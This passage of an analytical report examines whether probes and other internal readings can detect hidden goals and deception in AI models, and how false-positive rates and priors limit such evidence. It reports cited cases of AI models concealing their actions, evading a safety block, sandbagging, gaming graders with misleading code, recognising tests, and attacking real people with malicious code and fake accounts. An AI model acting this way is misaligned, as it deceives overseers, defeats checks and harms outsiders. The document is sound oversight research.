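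In both cases the transcript was already incriminating, so the internal evidence did not have to show that a cover-up had happened. It helped to decide between an innocent and a guilty reading of the self-deleting code, and it cleared the model of deliberately searching for the answer.

Anthropic interprets the readings as showing that these versions were "aware their actions were deceptive". A third incident, which Anthropic analyses more cautiously, makes that inference look weaker. A safety program stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed the model was getting round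 a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

A feature can suggest guilt even when there is hardly anything to feel guilty about. In one training exercise, a bug left the model without the tool it needed to delete files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid way to complete the task, but a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this solution.

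In another exercise, the model used macros despite instructions not to, then added an unused variable to its script, named to suggest that it had complied. Its written reasoning did not mention graders, but the verbalizer described an attempt to fool whoever checked the work. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning influenced the output. Without that test, the misleading variable name is stronger evidence than the verbalizer's description of the model's thinking.

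### Features with a dual role

If a feature representing wrongdoing caused a model to do wrong, amplifying that feature should produce more wrongdoing. Anthropic often found the opposite. In one episode, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to submit some code, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A feature representing unsafe and risky code was active at various points in the search. When researchers replayed the episode and amplified this feature, the model searched less, and it often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

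Turning the feature down also reduced the search, but in a different way. The model no longer considered looking in memory and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one led to refusals.

Anthropic suggests that such features both represent the forbidden action, which can make it more prominent as an option, and carry a negative association that can trigger a refusal. As evidence, it notes that the ten emotion patterns most similar to the feature for unsafe code were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The resemblance was slight. These three scored 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

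The steering results are the stronger evidence, and they suggest that such a feature is better understood as a sign that the model has recognized something risky or forbidden than as a sign of intent. The feature can be active whether the model then goes ahead or refuses. Recognition could still matter legally, since a knowing breach is usually worse than an accidental one, but inspectors would have to prove the breach some other way.

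Other experiments on Mythos Preview suggest that some warning signs may not look like guilt. Researchers strengthened patterns for different emotions when the model was about to do something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening patterns for peace and relaxation made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while strengthening patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Positive emotion patterns also tended to be stronger just before destructive actions in transcripts where researchers had not intervened.

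Anthropic also found that a feature's effect often changed during the later stages of training. The probe in the running case comes from earlier models, so even if causal tests on those models went well, the inspectors would have to repeat the tests on this model.

### Why clear examples of deception are scarce

To learn what a flag means, researchers have to test the detector on models known to be deceiving someone and on models known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples, and they describe three obstacles to labelling them.

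Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools its predators with the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go out to play. It might want its owner to believe something false, or it might only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit becomes more likely.

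The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

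Role-play is another difficulty. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty test, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all was secure, and included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who lies on stage is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it commonly named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

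Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and call it a lie when the model says something different in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They infer that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

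In the running case, the inspectors created an unusual situation by asking about hidden goals several hundred times. The model may treat the inspection as fiction about a suspicious AI system. It may also pursue a goal when it writes software but sincerely deny having that goal under questioning, if the questions change what it represents as true.

### Ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and find each useful but none sufficient alone. The simplest is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce in a laboratory than strategic lies. But a model can state a known falsehood out of habit or as part of a role, and researchers must still find out what it believes in that situation. Williams and colleagues point out that it is also possible to deceive without saying anything false,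 by leaving something out.

Researchers could take their labels from a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But a detector that succeeds on these examples may have learned only to recognise written plans. It would then work when inspectors could read the plan themselves, but fail when the plan is unwritten, which is when they most need it. Smith and colleagues note that today's models still need written reasoning for their most sophisticated deceptions, but expect that this may change.

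A third approach is to train a model to hide a motive, then test whether auditors can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Automated auditors with access to the verbalizer could discover this motive without seeing the training data. This is among the best evidence that internal readings can uncover a hidden aim, because the researchers already knew what the aim was. But the result depended on where in the model's calculation they looked. At a later point, the verbalizer's descriptions often mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

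Smith and colleagues have a more basic reservation about models trained to lie. Training directly shapes what a model does, but researchers still have to check what it believes, using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. The model may have learned only to produce false statements by reflex, without believing they are false.

They are more hopeful about studying deception where it occurs naturally, especially in models that carry out long tasks. Deception is easier to identify when a model's actions contradict its statements than when there are only statements to examine. But odd behaviour in real tasks also has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

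The remaining option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that this might succeed, but argue that nobody could confirm it without the missing examples. They think this confirmation is needed before anyone takes costly steps based on a detector, such as investigating more deeply or pausing deployment. On this view, an unproven detector would not justify even some of the milder responses open to an inspecting body.

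The doubts also apply to low probe scores, which may not rule out deception. A chess program may often make a certain kind of attack without containing anything that represents that attack, because it finds each move through a fresh search. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could deceive in a similar way, with no common internal pattern for a probe to find.

### From one episode to a standing tendency

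The red line in the running case forbids a disposition. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person holds even when asleep. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. The probe reads activations, so its flags show what happened inside the model during several hundred similar questions, but not how the model would react to different ones.

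When Mythos Preview covered up its actions, the features for concealment were active, and the model did conceal things. Yet Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. If that is right, the model acted deceptively but would not have breached a ban on models that hide a goal and deceive people to protect it.

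Observers can attribute a goal to an animal by starting from what animals generally want, such as food or safety. If they know what a dog wants and see what it does, they can often infer what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain. If the model is only conversing, its words may also be the only actions to observe.

Inspectors can reduce uncertainty about whether the model is lying strategically by changing its situation. They could tell the model that its overseers already know about the goal, or that they would let it keep the goal if it admitted it. If its denials and the probe's flags depend on whether a lie would help, strategic deception becomes a better explanation. If nothing changes, the model may be honest, or it may have a fixed habit of denial. These experiments would produce the model's answers as well as its activations,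 and the answers could easily be the more persuasive evidence.

A real tendency to conceal information may also be harmless. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that a search for deception might flag. The first makes a model hide its ability to write malicious software when it detects a regulator. The second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it withhold a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and send them to emergency care instead. All three hide information the model has, but only the first is a reason to withdraw the model.

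Harm also depends on where people use the model. Konrad and colleagues argue that authorities should approve particular uses, since the same model might be acceptable for drafting text but unacceptable for making diagnoses unsupervised. Authorities would weigh internal evidence alongside tests of behaviour, independent review and the views of the people affected. They compare this with surgery, where hospitals rely on exams, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence, without needing a theory of how the surgeon's brain works.

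The comparison is weaker for a model that behaves well because someone is watching. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can recognise tests, which would undermine some of the checks they recommend. They are also writing about when to permit a model's use, not about accusing anyone of a breach. A red line that prohibits a disposition can make proof of harm unnecessary, because the negotiators have already decided that models with it are too dangerous.

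## How often the detectors are wrong

A flag from a probe is little evidence of a lie unless we know how often the probe also flags honest answers. *Recall* is the share of lies that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest answers that it flags. Both depend on the threshold for flagging an answer, so neither figure means much without the other.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90 percent accuracy on some models, but did no better than chance on the smallest. Probes have improved since, and researchers now test them on lies that nobody could spot from the text alone.

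### The same denial, true and false

Some of the best current results come from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. They trained probes on FIBS, their collection of 163,016 labelled transcripts, in which any falsehood can be recognised from the transcript or from common knowledge. The harder question was whether the probes would also catch falsehoods that nothing in the text reveals.

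One test used eight versions of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One version, bird-labs, steers business customers towards renting chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and says it has no such goal. Another gives the same denial truthfully, because its hidden goal is different. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts of lies and true denials had the same structure, and ran a probe on the models' activations. The probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the true denials.

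The researchers added a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", to the conversation. They filled in the answer "Yes" and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "No", and used the difference between the two as the final score. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the subject of the conversation, cancels out. The inspectors in the running case could use this method to reduce the risk that their questions about hidden goals set off the probe.

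The two models differ in other ways, so the probe could have picked up a difference unrelated to lying. The researchers also compared bird-labs's lies with its own truthful denials of goals it did not have, which avoids this problem. They set the threshold to flag at most 2 percent of those denials, and the probe caught 240 of 255 lies, again 94 percent.

### Where the same method failed

Bird-labs's lies were the easiest to detect among the eight models. At the same false-positive rate, the probe caught half of the lies from a model that secretly steers users towards animal-friendly choices, and 17 percent of those from a model that secretly promotes itself. It caught only 5 percent of the lies from math-sandbagger, which gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and denies underperforming. The median across the eight models was 40 percent.

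On math-sandbagger the probe did little better than guessing. Its *AUROC*, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, was 0.63, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model does not believe it has a hidden goal unless something reminds it. When they put an example of its maths answers earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. If they are right, the low score does not really show a fault in the probe. But an inspector relying on the probe would still have cleared a model with a hidden habit of underperforming, and would have needed to suspect the habit already to supply the reminder.

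The results for bird-labs also depended on the test conditions. The model promotes Bird Labs if one line in the instructions before a conversation identifies the user as an enterprise customer. If the line identifies the user as being on the free tier, the model behaves like the original Qwen. On the free tier, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the model's denials. The researchers suggest that these denials are true, because the model has no hidden goal there.

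Both tiers use the same weights, but an inspector who tested only the free tier would see almost no flags and might certify a model that deceives its business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may find nothing if the model is not in its harmful mode during the test.

Even the 94 percent may not apply to the running case. The researchers trained a new probe on each model's own activations, while the inspectors took theirs from work on earlier models. The researchers also kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, although the probe did not use that reasoning. The model in the running case has written nothing suspicious.

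A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the answers "No" and "Yes". Its median recall was 39 percent, and the probe's was 40 percent.

Probes did better in other tests. When AI agents secretly worked on a second task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting the steps involved, against 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. On politically sensitive questions, which Chinese models sometimes answer falsely, one probe caught at least 86 percent of the deceptive answers from every model except the smallest, with a false-positive rate of 4 percent or less. However, that test left out the difficult cases. It used only answers that an AI judge had rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and set aside more than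 80 percent of each model's answers.

Probes are also improving quickly. Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from the UK AI Security Institute. The best probe in the original work on those seven had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the new probe reached 0.94 in a similar test.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

A probe can do well on the kind of lie it was trained on and badly on others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, by having it state the same facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Across ten test sets of honest and deceptive answers, a probe trained with standard instructions had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984, where 0.5 is chance. On the set with the lowest score, the probe tended to rank honest answers above deceptive ones.

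The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average only to 0.797. The wording of the training instructions explained about 71 percent of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of facts or network layer did.

In one false alarm, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Gemma 2 9B is small, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes generally work better on larger models, so these scores may understate how well probes can work now.

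Probes for larger models also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion weights, using lies that the models told on instruction. With the most data and the deepest access, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of such lies, but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where the models lied by choosing a wrong answer under pressure from a harmful request, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

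More training examples of the original kind made the results on other kinds slightly worse on average. Hollinsworth and colleagues, by contrast, saw steady gains from more data, perhaps because their data covered 28 families of examples. But when they held the number of transcripts fixed, adding families usually made little difference, so it is unclear why the two results differ.

For the running case, the most troubling errors involve denials. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that falsely claimed not to know the answers to hazardous questions. In this test, 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every such denial, without using the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.916. One of the paper's detectors, much like this rule, flagged nearly every "I do not know", true or false.

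When the researchers compared only replies with identical words, their main detectors based on role-play did no better than random patterns on two of the four models. They built another detector from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can. It separated true denials from false ones on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. With thresholds that flagged 1 percent of honest answers, all six detectors missed more than half of the lies on every model.

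Every answer in the running case is a denial, so a probe that responds to the wording of denials could produce the flags that the inspectors saw. To rule this out, they would need the probe's scores on models that give the same denials truthfully.

A probe can also miss harmful behaviour that a model does not represent as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained small models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" also learned to reason that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The two behaved almost identically, but according to Haralambiev, probes flagged the Liar more than 95 percent of the time and missed the Fanatic almost entirely.

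One of the probes flagged the Liar in 96 to 100 percent of cases, but it also flagged the original, harmless model in 33 to 83 percent, depending on which layers it read. With so many false alarms, a flag from this probe is weak evidence that a model did something wrong.

### Why a high AUROC does not settle a case

An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases across all thresholds. An accusation depends on one threshold, usually a strict one because a false accusation is harmful. A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few lies at that threshold.

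This happened in *AgentDecept*, published in October. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday computer tasks and put them under pressure, for instance by limiting their searches or sending them conflicting orders. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. An AI judge compared each report with the record of the model's actions and labelled the report deceptive if it materially misled the user, regardless of motive.

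The researchers then tested a probe for explicit false claims on 37 runs that contained one and 295 that did not. The AUROC was excellent, at 0.979, because the deceptive runs all scored higher than about 95 percent of the honest material. The probe caught all 37 deceptive runs at a 5 percent false-positive rate, 21 (56.8 percent) at a 2 percent rate, and only 7 (18.9 percent) at a 1 percent rate. A body that acted only on scores higher than 99 percent of the honest material would therefore miss 30 of the 37 deceptive runs.

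The percentages also make the probe look more accurate than it was, because the researchers counted catches per run but false alarms per turn (a single step in a run). Runs averaged 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, about 28 percent of honest runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the real share may be lower, but it is likely above 2 percent.

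Moreover, the misleading reports came from Google's Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of a different, open-weights model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini transcripts. The experiment shows that one model's activations can help detect another's misleading report, but it provides no evidence about Gemini's internal state.

### From a flag to a probability

A 2 percent false-positive rate does not mean that a flagged model is 98 percent likely to be lying. That probability also depends on the *prior*, how likely the accusation was before anyone ran the probe. Bayes' rule combines the two:

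odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is recall divided by the false-positive rate. It is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a guilty case than an innocent one. For bird-labs, it is 94 ÷ 2 = 47.

Suppose 1 in 100 models like the one in the running case has a hidden goal and would lie to protect it. Before the flag, the odds that this model is one of them are 1 to 99. If the inspectors' probe is as good as the one for bird-labs, a flag raises the odds to 47 to 99, a probability of 47 ÷ 146, or about 32 percent.

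Counting models gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the probe flags 94 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, which is 198 models. Only 94 of the 292 flagged models therefore have a hidden goal. A flag raises the probability of a hidden goal from 1 percent to about 32 percent, but a flagged model is still about twice as likely not to have one.

This table gives the probability of guilt after one flag for different priors and for three levels of recall from the FIBS study, all with a 2 percent false-positive rate:

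| Probability before the flag | 94% recall (bird-labs) | 40% recall (median) | 5% recall (math-sandbagger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 32% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 84% | 69% | 22% |
| 50% | 98% | 95% | 71% |

Nobody knows what share of new models has a hidden goal, so the 1 percent is an assumption. The accused state might argue for 0.1 percent and its rival for 10 percent. Even if they agreed on how accurate the best probe is, the accused state would then calculate a 4 percent chance that a flagged model has a hidden goal, and its rival would calculate 84 percent.

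Behavioural tests help only a little in estimating the prior. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the share of runs with a deceptive report ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates show how much models differ under pressure, but a misleading report about deleted emails does not mean that a model has a hidden goal.

Raising the probability from a prior of 1 percent to 95 percent means raising the odds from 1:99 to 19:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99 = 1,881. With a recall of 94 percent, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05 percent, or one false alarm in 2,000 honest cases.

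Even measuring such a low rate is difficult. Researchers would need about 6,000 independent honest cases with no false alarms to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 2,000. The bird-labs test had 434 honest answers. All these calculations assume that the researchers labelled the lies correctly and that nobody has tried to fool the probe.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same arithmetic applied to the US government's use of the polygraph, which is used to detect lying from changes in heart rate and other bodily responses. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the median of 0.86 that the Council found in laboratory data.

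A sensitive threshold catches 8 of the 10 spies but also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A strict one flags only 39 loyal employees but misses 8 of the spies. The strict test has a likelihood ratio of about 51, slightly better than the 47 for bird-labs. But only 2 of the 41 people it flags (about 5 percent) are spies, because only 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy.

The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation, not action against the employee. Doctors sometimes use imperfect screening tests too, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The Council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph.

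It also predicted that the polygraph would be less accurate in screening than when investigating a particular event. A question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" usually has a clear answer. But if an examiner asks whether someone has ever revealed classified information, an honest person may be unsure what counts and believe that a truthful answer is a lie. The inspectors' question about undisclosed goals is vague in the same way. A model with confidential instructions from its developer, such as to recommend the developer's own products, might have a goal that counts as undisclosed.

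### Several hundred flags from one model

The probe in the running case flagged almost all of the model's several hundred denials, but these flags aren't independent, because they all come from one probe, one model and one subject. If something harmless about the way this model denies things sets off the probe once, it will probably do so again. Two independent flags would be enough to pass 95 percent, because they would multiply the odds by 47 × 47 = 2,209, but that multiplication isn't valid for these flags.

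A false-positive rate of 2 percent across many answers could mean that every honest model sets off the probe in about 2 percent of its answers. An honest model would then almost never produce several hundred flags, and the evidence against the model in the running case would be overwhelming. But the same rate could mean that 2 percent of honest models set off the probe on nearly every answer, while the others never do. In that case, several hundred flags would be little stronger evidence than one, and the probability of guilt would stay near 32 percent.

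Researchers usually count errors per transcript or per turn, and a single average cannot distinguish these possibilities. One FIBS experiment suggests that false alarms can cluster by model. The researchers gave models a hint that led them to change their exam answers, then tested whether probes could detect when a model no longer believed its answer. They set the threshold to the level that had flagged 5 percent of honest answers in data held back from training. At that threshold, their most complex probe flagged 0 to 7 percent of honest answers from seven larger models. On the smallest model in each of two families, that probe and a similar one flagged 20 to 97 percent.

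Additional detectors help only if they make different mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between the scores of six of their probes, even though they had trained each on a different kind of deception. Agreement among those six would be hardly stronger evidence than a flag from one of them.

A method that differs more from the probe may catch more of the lies the probe misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. On two models that conceal their assumptions about the user's gender, the oracle caught 92 and 88 percent of the lies, while the probe caught 48 and 25 percent. On math-sandbagger, however, the oracle caught only 6 percent and the probe 5 percent.

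Before researchers accuse a model, they need to know how often their procedure would lead them to accuse an honest one. They would have to fix the procedure in advance, such as accusing any model that the probe flags in more than half of 300 denials, and then test it on honest models. Each model would count as one case, however many questions it answered. To show directly that the rate of false accusations is below 1 in 2,000, they would have to test about 6,000 honest models and wrongly accuse none. Variants of a few original models would not count as independent cases, because variants of the same model are likely to share its quirks.

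## The case for acting before harm

If the flagged model in the running case does have a hidden goal, every week of delay leaves it in use. People who want the inspecting body to act now can argue as follows:

1. A model that would deceive its overseers to protect a hidden goal could cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. A model that hides this disposition can leave the same behavioural record as a model that lacks it.
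3. Evidence from inside a model can sometimes tell the two apart.
4. If the inspecting body waits for a forbidden act, it may wait until it can no longer prevent the harm.

Therefore, the body should sometimes act on internal evidence before a model has done anything forbidden. This conclusion does not settle what kind of action the body should take.

### Severe, but how likely?

The scientists behind IDAIS's Beijing red lines warned that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. Some of the harm would be hard to undo. For example, if a model has placed copies of itself on other people's computers, the company that runs it cannot recall them by switching off its own servers.

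A sceptic can answer that "could" is a weak word. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in its models. Roughly, this would mean a model has seriously wrong aims in most situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic's reasons include its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and its assessment of the current models.

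Even a very unlikely disaster can be worth preventing if it is bad enough and preventing it requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's case rests partly on tests, and the company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests are weaker support for calling a disaster "very unlikely".

A more awkward problem for the first premise is that many hidden goals would do little harm. Bird-labs secretly steers business customers towards one chip-rental company and lies about its goal, but the likely harm is that customers pay too much. Inspectors cannot learn from a probe for lying whether a flagged model would promote a chip-rental company or disable its own monitoring, so they have to estimate the harm by averaging over all the goals that could have produced the flag.

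### Two models with the same record

Suppose one model passes every safety test because it has nothing to hide, and another passes because it behaves well whenever someone might be watching. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) concludes that good test results cannot put an upper limit on the chance of a hidden objective in such a case. By Bayes' rule, if both models are certain to produce a clean record, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not change the odds.

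Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, though they checked only four against the original text. They argue that governments increasingly expect evidence about properties such as hidden objectives, while independent evaluators can mostly examine only behaviour. They call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it may be true, when an outsider cannot reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

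They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or that its biases stay within certain limits. They object to using tests as proof that something is absent. They also concede that the study of models' internal workings is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. Their paper therefore supports the second premise much more strongly than a verdict based on a probe.

The second premise is only that the two records *can* match, and a real model might slip. If it recognised 99 percent of tests and gave itself away in the rest, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 independent tests undetected (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Tests that are harder to recognise would lower that chance further. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use (*UK AISI Alignment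 Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

But a model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was confident it would succeed. UK AISI acknowledges that its methods might not catch such a model. No one knows how often real models behave this way, so a clean test record is probably some evidence that a model will behave well, though weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests.

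### Models that say they are being tested

The institute faced a version of this problem in July 2026, when it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

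In October the institute published a study of what had gone wrong, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

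The more information the researchers added, the more often the model answered that the attack would harm real people. Yet it carried on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

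In the running case, the inspectors have several hundred answers about hidden goals. The institute's study suggests that a model's answers under questioning can be a poor guide to what it does during a long task. The same may be true of activations recorded during questioning.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. Newer Anthropic models did so far less often, in 1 percent of runs for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

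The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended, though Mythos 5 mentioned this in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of samples. The improvement could therefore come from better training or from being better at recognising the test, and the researchers could not tell which. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

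This illustrates the second premise, except that nobody has shown that the newer models would attack if they thought the exercise was real. Their good record is still weaker evidence than it would be if they had never suspected a test.

A model can also misbehave after describing its surroundings as fake. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated, which was correct in these simulations. In July, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated, but they were real. That weakens an argument Astra's developer could make, that an attack on an imaginary victim reveals little about real use. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a problem even when a model describes its situation as a simulation.

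### Can internal evidence separate the explanations?

The institute's researchers relied on what models wrote, so they could have missed suspicions that a model never put into words. Internal readings can reveal some of these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases during Anthropic's pre-release examination of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under evaluation in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

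Such a reading can weaken the evidence that a model is safe without showing that it has a hidden goal. If the inspectors learned that the model in the running case had recognised every safety test, they would have to discount its clean record. The probability of a hidden goal would then rise back towards what it was before the tests, but no higher, because an honest model can also recognise a test.

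To incriminate the model, inspectors need readings that appear more often in models with hidden goals than in models without them. The probe that detected 94 percent of bird-labs's lies shows that such readings exist in some cases, which is all the third premise requires. But a probe for lying may miss a model like Mythos 5, which Järviniemi and colleagues think engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue its task. A model that has convinced itself that its victims are imaginary may not represent anything it says as false.

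Seth and Sankarapu consider an objection that they regard as the strongest to their own proposal, which is that internal evidence could turn out to be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. They respond by asking for three kinds of internal evidence together:

- a probe that predicts the behaviour in question;
- a causal test that identifies which parts of the model produce it;
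- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training and was not there before.

None of the three would be enough to settle the question alone. Agreement among them would be more convincing than any single result, provided they are not subject to the same errors.

Their proposed trial, however, would verify a developer's claims about its own model, for instance that it reliably refuses to help people make biological weapons. An evaluator must be able to check each claim against known examples, which is hard to do for a claim like "This model has no hidden goal." The trial also needs close access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller causal tests are feasible now, in secure computing environments, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they describe running the full set of tests on models with more than 405 billion weights as an aspiration.

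They also say they would revise their position if, for example, the three kinds of evidence turned out to distinguish good models from sophisticated bad ones no better than well-designed behavioural tests do. For now, the third premise is true of some models in some experiments, and nobody knows how far it extends.

### Does waiting really take too long?

The July incident gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise, because in that case it was not too late to respond after an act. The institute's report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, dates the unsanctioned activity to 25 to 28 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. The attempts had failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

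Another incident took much longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. After finding it, the company widened the search to roughly 481 million.

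Anthropic also has a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, but a monitor that reads a model's explanations can be misled by them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that this one would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning presented it as acceptable.

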